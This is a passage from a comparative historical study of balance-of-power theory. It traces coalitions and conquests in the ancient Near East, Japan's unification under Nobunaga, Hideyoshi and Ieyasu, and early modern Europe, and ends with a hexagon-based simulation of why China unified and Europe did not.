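The Medes were a new partner. Kaufman and colleagues describe how an expanding empire pushes against peoples outside the system, who then organize in response and become new opponents. The Medes fit this pattern well, since Assyrian kings had raided and taxed their towns for two centuries, giving Median chiefs reason to unite. The process may help a system escape from one dominant power, but in this case it took generations, and several of the older states no longer existed by then.

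### Four kingdoms and a short balance

Of the victors, Babylonia took over most of Assyria's lands in Syria and Mesopotamia, and Media dominated the highlands to the north and east. Neither tried to restore the state system of 900, and the Babylonian king Nebuchadnezzar II continued the Assyrian practice of deportation. Egypt was independent and still wanted Syria, until Nebuchadnezzar defeated its army at Carchemish in 605. Lydia controlled western Asia Minor.

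For about sixty years, none of the four powers conquered another. The Greek historian Herodotus says that a war between Media and Lydia ended after a solar eclipse, probably in 585, frightened both armies. A Babylonian and a ruler of Cilicia arranged the peace, and the Lydian king's daughter married the Median king's son. If the story is true, outsiders acted to stop a war that might have made one side too strong.

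The balance may have been weaker than it looks, because Media may not have been a centralized empire. In 1988 the historian Heleen Sancisi-Weerdenburg asked whether a Median empire had ever existed. Herodotus is the main source for it, archaeologists have found little trace of a central government, and no Median archive survives. Media may have been a loose alliance of chiefs who followed a successful war leader. Such an alliance could have helped destroy Nineveh and still fallen apart quickly.

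### Persia takes all four

Cyrus II became king of Anshan, in the old lands of Elam, in about 559. In 550 the Median king Astyages marched against him, but the Median army mutinied and handed Astyages over. Cyrus's small kingdom took control of a great power in one campaign, before any outside state had time to react.

Babylon may not have wanted to balance against Cyrus. In one inscription, its king Nabonidus presented Cyrus's victory over the Medes as the fulfilment of a promise the god Marduk had made to him in a dream. Nabonidus had feared the Medes, who were close and had blocked his plan to rebuild a temple at Harran. The Greeks similarly later welcomed Rome because it weakened the neighbour they already feared.

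Croesus of Lydia tried to balance against Cyrus. Herodotus says he had alliances with Egypt, Babylon and Sparta. This nominal coalition included most of the states that could have stopped Cyrus. Croesus fought him without a clear result in about 547, went home for the winter, dismissed his hired soldiers, and asked his allies to join him in the spring. Cyrus followed at once and took the Lydian capital, Sardis, after a two-week siege.

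Cyrus attacked Babylon next, winning a battle at Opis in 539 and entering the capital without another fight. His son Cambyses invaded Egypt in 525 with ships from Phoenician cities that Babylon had once ruled. Egypt had no strong ally left by then. Udjahorresnet, who had commanded Egypt's navy, entered Cambyses' service and helped present him as a legitimate pharaoh. Aissaoui (2026), in *A Regional International System or an International Society of States?*, uses the concept of bandwagoning to interpret this part of Egypt's history.

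### Why the second empire lasted

Assyria took more than two centuries to reach Egypt and soon lost it. Persia conquered the same lands and much more in twenty-five years. It held most of them for two centuries, although Egypt broke away for about sixty years after 404 BCE.

Persia was able to absorb the other powers partly because Assyria and Babylon had already removed dozens of local kings, built roads and provinces, and accustomed people to paying taxes to a distant capital. Cyrus had to defeat only a few large kingdoms, and each brought him its subjects, treasury and officials. The system after 612 BCE had the same number of great powers as many stable systems, but each conquest greatly strengthened the conqueror, so the first failure to balance was hard to reverse.

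Persian rule also seems to have been easier to maintain. Cyrus let Babylonian temples and officials continue their work, and Cambyses took Egyptian royal titles. Assyria never solved the problem of ruling Babylon, whose people were too proud to accept provincial status but which was too strong to leave alone. This contrast is easy to exaggerate, though. The clay cylinder that presents Cyrus as Babylon's liberator is a victor's inscription, and Palmisano stresses that Assyrian control was also flexible and varied by region.

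After Cambyses died in 522, revolts broke out in Babylonia, Elam, Media and Persia itself. Darius I claimed to have won nineteen battles in a single year to put them down. The rebels fought separately, and no foreign power was strong enough to exploit the crisis. The lack of such a rival was probably Persia's greatest advantage over Assyria. When Assyria fell into civil war, the Medes were a threat from across the mountains. Persia had absorbed the Medes, and its nearest independent neighbours were Greek cities and nomads.

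### Did ancient rulers think about balance?

Herbert Butterfield and Martin Wight, historians of the English School, held that the ancient world could not have had a balance-of-power system because it had no concept of one. If they were right, the failures described here would count less against balance-of-power theory, since nobody was trying to maintain a balance.

Aissaoui rejects this and argues that people practised balancing long before anyone named it. Most of the evidence comes from an earlier period, about 1600 to 1200 BCE, when the kings of Egypt, Babylonia, Assyria and the Hittites of Asia Minor exchanged envoys, made treaties and competed for vassals in Syria. The letters found at Amarna, in Egypt, show that these rulers paid close attention to one another's standing. This evidence makes it hard to claim that ninth-century Near Eastern kings could not have understood an alliance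 against a common threat, but it doesn't establish what they intended at Qarqar.

No text by any member of that coalition explains why it joined. But its rulers sent armies against the same expanding king four times in nine years, so they must have had some idea that he threatened more than one of them. They probably had no rule that states ought to help one another against the strongest. Such a rule is closer to what Butterfield and Wight meant when they wrote about modern Europe.

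Egypt offers the best evidence of deliberate balancing. Assyria had sacked Thebes within living memory, yet in 616, when Nabopolassar of Babylon was winning, an Egyptian army marched north to help the Assyrians. Another tried to retake Harran for them in 609. Egypt also occupied parts of Syria for itself, so preserving a balance was not its only aim, but it seems to have understood that a weak Assyria was safer than a strong Babylon.

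## The unification of Japan, 1467–1615

In the 1550s, about 120 regional lords in Japan governed their own domains, and each made war and peace as he chose. By the end of 1591, every surviving lord obeyed Toyotomi Hideyoshi. But the conquerors had often left defeated rulers in place, and many lords still had their own land, soldiers and laws.

### How the lords became independent

Japan's emperors had reigned for centuries without governing. In theory, power belonged to the shogun, a military ruler who acted in the emperor's name, and the Ashikaga family had held that office since the 1330s. The shogun appointed a governor to each province. *Instruments of Change* (Conlan 2010) traces the governors' strength to an edict of 1351 that let them spend half of their provinces' public taxes on military supplies. But the governors had to live in Kyoto, the capital, so their deputies ran the provinces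 and led the troops.

In 1467 an inheritance dispute in one governor's family grew into the Onin War, which lasted ten years. Two coalitions of governors fought in Kyoto from trenches three metres deep. Since neither side could win there, commanders encouraged their enemies' deputies to rebel. Asakura Takakage, the deputy in Echizen province, changed sides in 1471 and controlled the province within three years. By the end of the war the shogun governed little beyond the capital. *The Rebirth of the State* (Odell 2014) estimates that 25 to 30 governor families existed before the war and that at most 14 survived its immediate aftermath.

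The lords who replaced them are known as daimyo, or "great names". Under the old system, a landholder might owe taxes to several superiors at once. The Imagawa family ended this in its domain by taxing the villages directly and paying its vassals an income. It also issued its own code of law. The Hojo family surveyed all its land to find out how much each village could pay, and lords used such surveys to set how many soldiers each vassal owed. These were self-strengthening reforms in Hui's sense. By the 1550s several other families had copied them, so no lord was alone in using them.

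### A civil war or a state system?

One reasonable objection is that balance-of-power theory doesn't apply here because this was a civil war. The lords shared a language and an emperor, and the more ambitious ones wanted to restore a single government. On this view, the unifiers reunited a divided state.

The lords did, however, form a state system by Kaufman and colleagues' definition, because they controlled armies and dealt with one another independently. Odell also accepts that their domains essentially functioned as independent states by the 1550s. The objection is stronger on the lords' motives. Odell argues that the emperor's survival led them to expect reunification, and even to want it, which made it easier to accept a superior. A lord who submitted to Hideyoshi became the vassal of the emperor's regent rather than the subject of a foreign king.

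The Japanese case may therefore lead us to overestimate how readily fully sovereign rulers would submit. But it is good evidence of what rulers with armies and much to lose did when one of them became strong enough to destroy the rest. They had no outside power to call on, so only they could stop him.

### The coalitions against Nobunaga

Oda Nobunaga came from a family of deputy governors in central Japan. The Japan Society's *The Epoch of Unification (1568-1615)* (2003) describes how he beat a much larger invading army in 1560, conquered the neighbouring province of Mino in 1567, and marched on Kyoto the next year. There he installed Ashikaga Yoshiaki as shogun and kept the real power for himself.

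The lords nearest to Nobunaga soon resisted him. Azai Nagamasa held land beside his route to the capital, and Asakura Yoshikage ruled Echizen to the north. They fought him alongside the warrior monks of Enryakuji, a monastery outside Kyoto. In 1570 the abbot of Honganji, a fortified temple in Osaka, also called his followers to war. The abbot led a popular Buddhist sect whose leagues had their own armies and had ruled one province since 1488. The shogun, Yoshiaki, resented his position and, according to *Exploring Japanese History*, assembled a coalition of lords to surround Nobunaga. Its most dangerous member was Takeda Shingen, who held three provinces and parts of five others in the east. Shingen marched west in 1572 and won several victories, and in March 1573 Yoshiaki openly joined the war.

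The allies surrounded Nobunaga, but from the center he could reach each of them more easily than they could reach one another. Asakura took his army home for the winter while Shingen was still advancing. Then Shingen died of disease, and Nobunaga attacked the others one at a time. He banished Yoshiaki in August 1573. Before the end of September, Asakura and Azai had lost their wars and killed themselves.

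A second coalition formed around Honganji in 1576. The Mori, the leading family of western Japan, sheltered Yoshiaki and sent the temple supplies by sea. Uesugi Kenshin, a powerful northern lord, broke with Nobunaga and defeated one of his armies in 1577. But Kenshin died the following year, and his heirs fought over the succession. Nobunaga's ships cut the supply route, and Honganji surrendered in 1580.

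Nobunaga was lucky that two of his strongest enemies died when they did, but his own death helped his opponents much less. In June 1582, when he controlled 29 of Japan's 66 provinces and large parts of four others, one of his generals turned on him and killed him. Hideyoshi, another of his generals, was fighting the Mori. He quickly made peace with them, marched back, and defeated the killer within nine days of hearing the news. The Mori didn't pursue him. Hideyoshi could take over the organization Nobunaga had built, whereas a coalition that loses its leading member usually loses his army too.

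Streich (2012), in *The Balance of Power in Japan's Warring States Period*, gives four reasons why lords resisted late or not at all: they were far from the threat, several of them wanted to dominate, allies lacked experience and trust, and the leader was very powerful. Distance fits the 1570s well, since the Azai and Asakura fought years before the more distant Mori did. The leader's power probably mattered more in the 1580s.

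Odell suggests that lords opposed Nobunaga because he abandoned his court titles and seemed to want control of the emperor. This is a doubtful explanation for the first coalition, because it formed while Nobunaga was still the shogun's protector, and the Japan Society dates his refusal of the court's highest offices to 1582. His neighbours had a simpler reason to fight him in 1570, since he had just taken Mino and the capital.

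Nobunaga's treatment of the losers helps explain why resistance lasted so long. He gave the Azai and Asakura lands to his own vassals. When followers of the Honganji sect took over Echizen, he sent troops in 1575 with orders to search the mountains and kill everyone they found, and he had more than 12,000 prisoners killed. Like Qin's killing of defeated armies, this made it harder for the enemy to recover, but it also gave his remaining enemies little reason to surrender.

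### Hideyoshi's terms

Hideyoshi offered better terms than Nobunaga had. In 1585 he invaded the island of Shikoku, where Chosokabe Motochika surrendered after little more than a month. Motochika lost three provinces but kept the fourth, along with his life and his retainers. Samurai Archives contrasts this treatment with that of the Azai, Asakura and Takeda, whom Nobunaga all but eradicated.

The Shimazu, who were conquering Kyushu, the large southern island, got a similar settlement after refusing a better one. *Hideyoshi's Demand of Hostages, 1592*, a translated document with historical commentary, covers the negotiations. In November 1585 Hideyoshi ordered the Shimazu, in the emperor's name, to stop fighting their rivals, the Otomo. The next year he offered them half of two provinces on top of their home territory, but they invaded Otomo land instead. Hideyoshi then came south with more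 than 200,000 men and conquered Kyushu in five weeks. The Shimazu lost their recent conquests, but he granted them all of Satsuma, nearly all of Osumi and part of Hyuga.

| Opponent | War with Hideyoshi | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa Ieyasu | 1584–1585 | Submitted after a draw; in 1590 exchanged his old lands for six eastern provinces |
| Chosokabe | 1585 | Kept one province out of four |
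| Shimazu | 1587 | Kept most of their home territory |
| Hojo | 1590 | Lost everything |
| Lords of the far north | 1590–1591 | Some kept their domains and others lost them |

Suppose a lord has 100 units of land, would lose all of it if beaten, and thinks he has a 40 percent chance of holding off a conqueror. If he would also lose everything by surrendering, he should fight, because fighting leaves him with 40 units on average. But if he can keep 70 units by surrendering at once, he should fight only if his chance of winning is better than 70 percent. Each lord who surrenders also adds his troops to the conqueror's army, which lowers the next lord's chances.

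The Shimazu complicate this calculation because they fought first and still kept most of their home territory. Generous terms after a defeat make resistance less risky, but they also shorten the war, since a losing lord can save something by surrendering. Honganji had held out against Nobunaga for ten years.

Hideyoshi could also reward his followers with land from the lord he had just defeated. Most of the confiscated land on Shikoku went to men who had joined him after 1582, and according to Odell, his army grew after each settlement. Each conquest therefore added to his strength, even when he left the defeated lord in place. The Hojo, who ruled much of eastern Japan, were allied with Ieyasu by marriage. In 1590 Ieyasu joined the campaign against them anyway, and Hideyoshi moved him to their former lands.

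Samurai Archives notes that Hideyoshi could safely be lenient with families on the edge of the country, who might become useful and grateful allies. But in 1585 he used massacre and arson against Buddhist communities south of Osaka, which had no single lord who could surrender on their behalf and then govern them for him.

### Guns, surveys and hostages

Many historians give firearms a large part in Japan's unification. Portuguese merchants brought guns to Japan in 1543, and in 1575 Nobunaga's gunners, firing from behind wooden screens, destroyed a Takeda army at Nagashino. Conlan tested the importance of guns by counting the wounds in 94 battle reports from 1467 to 1600. Arrows caused 58 percent of the projectile wounds and guns 28 percent. Guns became dominant only in 1600, when they caused 80 percent.

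Nearly all of these reports come from western Japan, so they may understate how much Nobunaga relied on guns in the centre. But Conlan also points to the temple of Negoroji, which trained 300 skilled gunners before most lords had anything like them. It had too few other soldiers to stop Hideyoshi from burning most of it down in 1585. Conlan concludes that lords won by feeding, training and supplying large armies. He dates the crucial improvements to before the Onin War, while Odell dates them to after it. Either way, guns alone can't explain why one lord beat the others, because his rivals could buy or make them too.

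Hideyoshi's reforms helped him keep control more than they helped him win it. His national land survey ran mainly from 1587 to 1595, after he had subdued most of western Japan. In 1588 he ordered the confiscation of farmers' weapons, and in 1591 he forbade people to move between the classes of samurai, farmers and townspeople. Nobunaga had used surveys and disarmament in particular provinces, but Hideyoshi applied them to the whole country. Most samurai had to move into their lord's castle town, and villages could no longer easily raise armies like those that had fought for Honganji.

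The survey measured land by its expected yield in *koku*, a unit of about 180 litres of rice. This let officials compare distant domains, which made it easier to move a lord or calculate a reward. The orders for the Shimazu lands in *Documents Concerning the Survey and the Grant of the Shimadzu Fiefs* set death as the penalty for giving or accepting a bribe for a lenient assessment. The survey valued these lands at 578,733 *koku*, and in 1595 Hideyoshi left the family 559,533 *koku*, or 97 percent.

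He also helped the Shimazu lord move powerful vassals off their ancestral estates, including one family that had lived on its land for three and a half centuries. The commentary on the documents suggests that the lord was unlikely to object, since the move strengthened him against his own followers. Submitting to Hideyoshi could therefore give a lord more power at home, which is one reason to be careful about calling it simply a loss of independence.

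A lord who kept his army might still turn against Hideyoshi, so Hideyoshi took hostages. An order of November 1591 divided the Shimazu hostages into three groups that took turns in Kyoto for seven months each, and banned private swaps. Hideyoshi had once given a hostage himself, sending his mother to Ieyasu to secure their agreement.

### Sekigahara and Osaka

With no one left to conquer at home, Hideyoshi sent almost 160,000 men to Korea in 1592. He may have needed new land for his followers, though he also talked of conquering China. The Korean navy disrupted his supplies and a Chinese army drove his troops back. A second invasion in 1597 also failed.

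Hideyoshi died in September 1598, leaving a five-year-old son, Hideyori, and a council of five great lords to protect him. Ieyasu was the strongest of the five. His lands produced 2.5 million *koku*, about an eighth of the national total by the Japan Society's figures. Together, the other lords could easily have outweighed him.

A group of administrators led by Ishida Mitsunari accused Ieyasu of breaking his oaths and usurping authority, and powerful western lords marched to join them. But several of Hideyoshi's old generals disliked Ishida and sided with Ieyasu. The hostage system did little to prevent the split because it was meant to secure loyalty to Hideyoshi's family, and both sides claimed to be protecting his son.

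The armies met at Sekigahara in October 1600, with about 90,000 men on Ieyasu's side and 80,000 on the other. Kobayakawa Hideaki, a nephew of Hideyoshi's widow, had secretly promised to help Ieyasu. He waited for hours and then attacked his own allies. Historians commonly estimate that he had about 15,000 men, which would have changed the numbers to about 105,000 against 65,000. Another commander, Kikkawa Hiroie, had also made a deal with Ieyasu and kept the large Mori force out of the battle. Ieyasu beat a balancing coalition largely by bargaining with its members beforehand.

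Ieyasu was less generous afterward than Hideyoshi had been. He took the domains of 88 lords and reduced those of five more, confiscating land that accounted for a third of the country's estimated production. The Mori lost most of their land despite Kikkawa's deal. The Shimazu had also fought against Ieyasu, but they kept their home provinces because they were far away and difficult to attack.

The emperor appointed Ieyasu shogun in 1603. Hideyori, now just another lord, still lived in his father's castle at Osaka and was an obvious leader for any future revolt. Ieyasu besieged the castle in the winter of 1614, agreed to an armistice, and used it to fill in the moats. He stormed the castle the following summer, and Hideyori died there. No great lord had come to help Hideyori, and he had relied mainly on masterless samurai, many of whom had lost their positions when Ieyasu abolished their lords'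 domains after Sekigahara.

### Between hegemony and empire

Historians disagree about how much independence the lords kept. According to a summary by the blogger ahorbinski (*Book review*, 2011), Mary Elizabeth Berry's *Hideyoshi* (1982) describes Hideyoshi's settlement as essentially a federation and argues that the Tokugawa did not substantially change it. *The Tokugawa World* similarly describes a "compound state" made up of the shogun's government and the domains. The Japan Society's account, by contrast, presents Hideyoshi as able to move even the great lords around at will.

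Each description fits some lords better than others. Hideyoshi moved Ieyasu to the other side of the country's central mountains, but the Shimazu stayed in Satsuma. Lords collected taxes, kept soldiers and judged most disputes in their own domains, but they could not lawfully fight one another or form alliances, and the shogun could take their land. The shogun had more control than a hegemon has, but he did not rule the lords' domains directly, as a universal empire would. The system fits best in the band that Watson called dominion.

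The Tokugawa shoguns preserved this arrangement by making revolt hard to organize. Rules issued in 1615 required lords to get permission before repairing a castle or arranging a marriage. From 1635 most lords had to spend alternate periods in Edo, the shogun's city (now Tokyo), while their wives and heirs lived there permanently. Travelling back and forth and keeping two households used up much of their income. *Understanding Samurai Disloyalty* treats the families in Edo as hostages and questions whether obedience under such conditions counts as loyalty. The shoguns also placed trusted lords in strategic areas and restricted foreign trade, which made it harder for a rebel to find outside help.

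The lords also gained from the arrangement. A lord who obeyed could usually pass his domain on to his son without having to defend it against his neighbours, which few lords could have counted on in the 1550s.

Absorbing rivals by bargain left some of them with the means to fight again. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, the Shimazu domain of Satsuma and the Mori domain of Choshu bought modern weapons from abroad. Both families had been on the losing side in 1600. The two domains allied in 1866 and overthrew the shogunate in January 1868. Three years later the new government abolished the domains and put its own governors in charge of their territory.

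## Early modern Europe, where no state absorbed the rest

Between 1495 and 1815 the Habsburg family, Louis XIV of France and Napoleon each became strong enough to threaten most of Europe, but none absorbed it. Hui dates the start of this state system to the French invasion of Italy in late 1494. The following March, Spain, the emperor and several Italian states allied at Venice to drive the French out.

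The system's survival for 320 years, from the alliance at Venice to Napoleon's final defeat, is a little less impressive than it sounds. After the same length of time, in 336 BCE, the ancient Chinese system still had seven major independent states.

The main prize was usually Germany, most of which belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of several hundred principalities and cities under an elected emperor. The historian Brendan Simms thinks Germany mattered most because of its economic and military potential. *The 500 year war*, a review of his book in Prospect, finds this too centred on Germany but agrees that Europe's balance depended on the empire, which was "prey rather than predator".

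### The Habsburgs, 1519–1659

By 1519, Charles V had inherited Spain, the Netherlands, Austria, southern Italy and Spain's possessions in America, and the German princes had elected him emperor. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023), a study of how geography shaped the size of states, credits this to generations of marriages and dynastic luck. It adds that he ruled his kingdoms separately and never made them into one state.

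France, which had Habsburg land on most of its borders, resisted Charles V most persistently. In 1525 his army captured the French king, Francis I, at Pavia. Francis signed away Burgundy to get out of prison in Madrid, then broke his word once he was free. The pope and several Italian states, alarmed by Charles's victory, allied with Francis in 1526. The next year Charles's unpaid troops mutinied and sacked Rome, which embarrassed him but did not end the war. In 1536 Francis made an alliance with the Ottoman sultan Suleiman, whose armies were already threatening Austria.

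Other rulers joined Charles V, often for a reward. Henry VIII of England spent more time fighting France as Charles's ally than opposing him. Maurice of Saxony, a Protestant duke, helped Charles defeat a league of Protestant princes in 1547 and received the title and much of the land of his cousin. Five years later, with French money, Maurice changed sides and nearly captured Charles at Innsbruck.

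When Charles abdicated, he divided his lands between his son Philip II of Spain and his brother Ferdinand in Austria. Philip added Portugal in 1580, but he was also fighting a revolt in the Netherlands, which his successors did not give up trying to suppress until 1648. The Austrian branch came closest to controlling Germany in 1629, after Emperor Ferdinand II had defeated the Protestant princes and the king of Denmark. Sweden invaded the next year and soon had French subsidies. Catholic France, whose chief minister was a cardinal, openly joined the Protestant side in 1635. Protestant Saxony made peace with the emperor that year and joined him, and Catholic Bavaria fought for him for most of the war. The settlement of 1648 confirmed the German princes' autonomy, and Spain made peace with France in 1659.

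### Louis XIV, 1667–1713

France was now the strongest state on the continent. When Louis XIV invaded the Spanish Netherlands in 1667, England, Sweden and the Dutch Republic formed an alliance, and he settled for modest gains. He then broke up the alliance much as Qin might have. In a secret treaty of 1670 he promised Charles II of England money for help against the Dutch, and he also paid Sweden. In 1672 he invaded the Dutch Republic with England and two German prince-bishops on his side.

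The Dutch flooded their own land to stop Louis XIV. Within two years Spain, the emperor and several German princes were fighting France, and the English Parliament had refused to pay for more war. Louis had paid the English king for his support, but he could not as easily buy Parliament, which voted the king's taxes.

Louis XIV's later opponents held together better. William of Orange, the Dutch leader, became king of England in 1689, which joined the two richest trading states in Europe against France. They and the emperor led a coalition that fought Louis until 1697. In 1700 the last Habsburg king of Spain died and left his whole empire to Louis's grandson Philip. England, the Dutch and Austria went to war again. Spain and Bavaria fought on the French side, as did Portugal and Savoy until both changed sides in 1703.

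The allies wanted to give Spain to an Austrian archduke, but in 1711 he unexpectedly inherited Austria and became emperor. Giving him Spain as well would have rebuilt much of the empire of Charles V. Britain made peace instead. Under the settlement of 1713, Philip kept Spain and its colonies but gave up his claim to the French throne, while Austria received the Spanish Netherlands and lands in Italy. Britain's desertion of an ally who was about to become too strong is consistent with balancing, but its ministers were also tired of the war and had begun secret talks with France before the archduke's inheritance.

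Louis wanted land on his borders, glory, and neighbours who deferred to him, which counts as hegemony on Watson's scale. He probably never intended to rule Europe directly.

### Napoleon, 1799–1815

Napoleon came much closer to empire, and for years his rivals cooperated as poorly as Qin's had. Prussia made peace with France in 1795 and stayed neutral for eleven years. It was still hesitating in December 1805, when Napoleon beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. In 1806 it went to war while the Russians were still far away, and lost most of its army within weeks. Russia lost too, allied with Napoleon in 1807, and used the alliance to take Finland from Sweden. Austria fought again in 1809, without help from Prussia or Russia, and lost.

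Other states gained by joining Napoleon. Bavaria, Württemberg and Saxony all became kingdoms, and most also received their neighbours' land. Only Britain opposed France almost continuously, and it could not defeat the French army on its own. Hui thinks that in 1810 Napoleon was close to bringing Europe under one power, as had happened in China.

In 1812 Napoleon invaded Russia with about 600,000 men, half of them from his allies, and lost most of them. Prussia changed sides early the next year. Napoleon raised another army and beat the Prussians and Russians twice in May 1813, but Austria joined them in August. Bavaria deserted him in October, and Saxon troops changed sides during the battle of Leipzig, which he lost. In March 1814 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia promised not to make peace separately, and Britain agreed to pay the others a large subsidy. Napoleon abdicated a month later.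 The same powers mobilized at once when he returned in 1815.

### Expensive armies and sold offices

Hui starts her explanation with the would-be conquerors, who she thinks were surprisingly weak. France and the Habsburgs both relied on self-weakening expedients, hiring armies through military contractors, borrowing from bankers and selling public offices.

Mercenaries wanted their pay every month, but taxes came in slowly through the year. Lenders doubted that kings would repay them, so they demanded control over future taxes, often including the right to collect them. For example, a king with 100 units of revenue and a war that costs 150 might borrow 50 and sign over 20 units of each later year's taxes. If the war continued, he would be 70 short the next year and would have to offer a new lender even more. Officials who had bought their posts also kept part of the taxes they collected,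 and the king could not remove them without compensating them.

The Habsburg wars offer plenty of evidence for this. The troops who sacked Rome were mutinying over pay. Philip II defaulted in 1557, France defaulted at about the same time, and the two made peace in 1559. In the 1620s Ferdinand II got a huge army from a contractor, Albrecht von Wallenstein, but came to distrust him so much that he had him killed in 1634. Hui describes the result as a balance of weaknesses and borrows the historian Paul Kennedy's image of two exhausted boxers clinging to each other.

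France had earlier begun to reform. In 1422, when the English king was the official heir to the French throne, Charles VII began fighting to recover his kingdom. He raised taxes sharply and in 1445 created twenty permanent companies of cavalry, which Hui calls Europe's first standing army. But he kept hiring mercenary infantry and selling offices, and when his successors invaded Italy, they found these methods easier than reform. The Habsburgs then copied the methods from France, so competition spread bad institutions as well as good ones.

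Louis XIV is harder to fit into this account. His ministers took control of much of the army from contractors, and by the 1690s it had nearly 400,000 men on paper. He still sold offices in large numbers to pay for it. Hui's article says little about him. His reign suggests that a strong royal army was not enough to absorb the other states without a better way to fund it.

States that reformed later did better. Prussia, which foreign armies had overrun in the Thirty Years' War, built up its own administration and beat Austria in 1740. Russia beat Sweden in 1709. Prussia, Russia and Austria then divided up Poland, one of Europe's largest states, and took the last of it in 1795. No coalition came to Poland's rescue.

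The French Revolution abolished the sale of offices and the old tax system, and introduced conscription. In Hui's view, this made French conquest possible, but the reforms came too late and too suddenly. Qin had improved on methods its neighbours already used, so for decades it did not look especially dangerous. France invented its system in a few years, during a revolution, and frightened Europe's monarchies.

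Napoleon also relied on allies for much of his army. Hui points out that Qin invaded Chu with 600,000 men from its own population, while Napoleon had to get half of that number from allies, even though France had about 25 million people, perhaps more than all the Warring States combined. Ancient Chinese troop figures are doubtful, but Napoleon certainly depended on allies, and this limited what he could do to the states he defeated. Qin killed captured armies, whereas Napoleon needed Prussian and Austrian soldiers for his next war and so left both states with the means to rebuild. In Spain, men from the disbanded army became guerrillas. His conquests were also harder to govern than Qin's because most had weaker administrations for him to take over.

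Britain, meanwhile, borrowed more successfully than any other state. This seems to conflict with Hui's argument that loans helped ruin the Habsburgs. She answers that Britain's public credit rested on the government's ability to raise money directly from its population. The distinction is fair, and one can check it without knowing who won, since the English crown's own officials were collecting customs and excise by the 1680s. Britain could then use its wealth to tempt Napoleon's allies away.

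### Rulers who had to ask

Hui's article leaves open why Europeans used these expedients when the Chinese states did not. The political scientist Jørgen Møller offers an answer in *The Medieval Roots of Democracy* (2015), though his subject is the origins of accountable government. When European rulers began building large states after the changes in warfare of the sixteenth century, medieval institutions that could constrain them were already in place. Many kings needed an assembly's consent for new taxes, towns governed themselves, and nobles and clergy had legal privileges.

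The church also helped keep Europe divided. It was present in every parish, controlled most education until the universities became independent, and had its own reasons to keep secular rulers weak. For much of the period from the eleventh to the thirteenth century, popes fought the emperors, who were the rulers most likely to unite Germany and Italy.

A ruler who cannot impose a tax has to borrow, bargain or sell something, so Møller's argument can explain Hui's. It also fits the Habsburg troubles. Spanish towns revolted against Charles V in 1520, partly over taxes, and new taxes and lost privileges helped cause the Dutch revolt against his son.

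Representative institutions may have hindered conquerors more than their targets. They could also have weakened defenders, who needed money too, but assemblies were more willing to pay for defence than for a king's claims in Italy. Møller argues that rulers could channel their authority through these institutions, and England and the Dutch Republic are good examples. Lenders trusted a debt that an assembly of taxpayers had approved.

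The French Revolution is some of the best evidence for this view. After 1789 France abolished the privileges of its nobles, clergy, towns and provinces, and within twenty years it dominated the continent. But this is only one case, and the Revolution changed many other things at the same time. Medieval institutions also can't explain why Napoleon lost, since France had got rid of most of them by then.

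### Help from the edges

Ludwig Dehio, a German historian writing just after the Second World War, put less weight on the states in the middle of Europe. He thought they would probably have lost on their own, but that new powers at the edges of the system saved them each time by bringing in resources from outside it.

Before each major war in early modern Europe, the leading continental power might have looked strong enough to beat everyone nearby, but it could not cut its enemies off from silver, grain or men that came from elsewhere. The Ottomans tied down Charles V. England and the Dutch used the profits of overseas trade to fight Philip II and later Louis XIV. Britain paid for the wars against Napoleon, and Russia had so much land and so many soldiers that he occupied Moscow without winning the war.

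Dehio's explanation depends on the edge powers being unable or unwilling to take over, which can't be assumed, since Qin and Rome were both on the edge of the systems they conquered. Russian troops marched into Paris in 1814, and the tsar then took them home. He may have been satisfied with his gains in Poland, but he also had to consider Austria, Prussia and Britain, which were all armed and on the winning side. The powers on the eastern edge also did little against Louis XIV. The Ottomans helped him by attacking Austria, and Russia was busy with Sweden.

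### Building a continent out of hexagons

Other scholars look for a cause that predates these states. The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), asks why nobody rebuilt the Roman empire. In a passage that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues quote, he describes Europe after Rome as having "multiple states that did not dramatically differ in terms of capabilities". If so, there was usually no single leading state for the others to fear.

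Geography may explain why no state absorbed the rest of Europe. Jared Diamond argued in the 1990s that mountains, forests and an indented coast had kept Europe divided, while open plains and long rivers had helped to unite China. The economic historian Philip Hoffman replied that China is much more mountainous than Europe. Even in China's traditional farming regions south of the Great Wall, a third of the land is above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 percent of Europe.

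Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested the idea with a simulation. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Of these, 1,415 make up China and 1,285 make up western Europe. Every hexagon begins in 1000 BCE as an independent state, and the simulation runs to 1500 CE in steps of five years. In each step:

1. A hexagon may get into a border conflict. Fertile hexagons do so more often, on the assumption that they are more tempting targets, and their opponents are also more likely to be fertile.
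2. If the two hexagons belong to different states, there is a war. A state's strength is the total farm output of all its territory, and the winner takes the one hexagon it was fighting over.
3. Hexagons on a state's border may break away. This is likelier on difficult terrain and in states with long frontiers.

Conflicts across the sea are a tenth as likely as conflicts on land, and a state can use only a third of its overseas resources in a war. The chance that state A beats state B is:

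A's output ÷ [(A's output + B's output) × (1 + obstacle)]

The obstacle is zero on easy ground and rises with rugged terrain, heat and cold. Suppose A has an output of 30 and B has 10. On easy ground, A wins 75 percent of the time and B 25 percent. On very rugged ground the obstacle is 2, so A wins 25 percent of the time and B about 8 percent. The other two-thirds of wars end in stalemate, which is the main way mountains protect weak states.

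The researchers ran the simulation 30 times and measured how unified each region was by squaring each state's share of it and adding up the results. A region held by one state scores 1, and a region split equally among five states scores 0.2. On average, China passed 0.5 around 500 CE and was close to 1 by the end, when Europe was still at about 0.2. Europe usually contained several medium-sized states, some of which roughly resembled France or Spain.

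The most informative runs changed the map.

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | China unifies; Europe stays divided |
| Made all land equally fertile | Almost the same |
| Removed every obstacle, including the sea | China still unifies first; an empire from eastern Europe conquers the west a few centuries later |
| Did both | The two regions unify at a similar pace |

Either obstacles or the location of good farmland is therefore enough on its own to make China unify before Europe. The location of mountains matters more than their total amount. The Alps and Pyrenees separate Europe's fertile areas from one another, while most of China's mountains lie to the south and west of its great northern plain. The result held under many changes to the data and to the rules about who fights whom.

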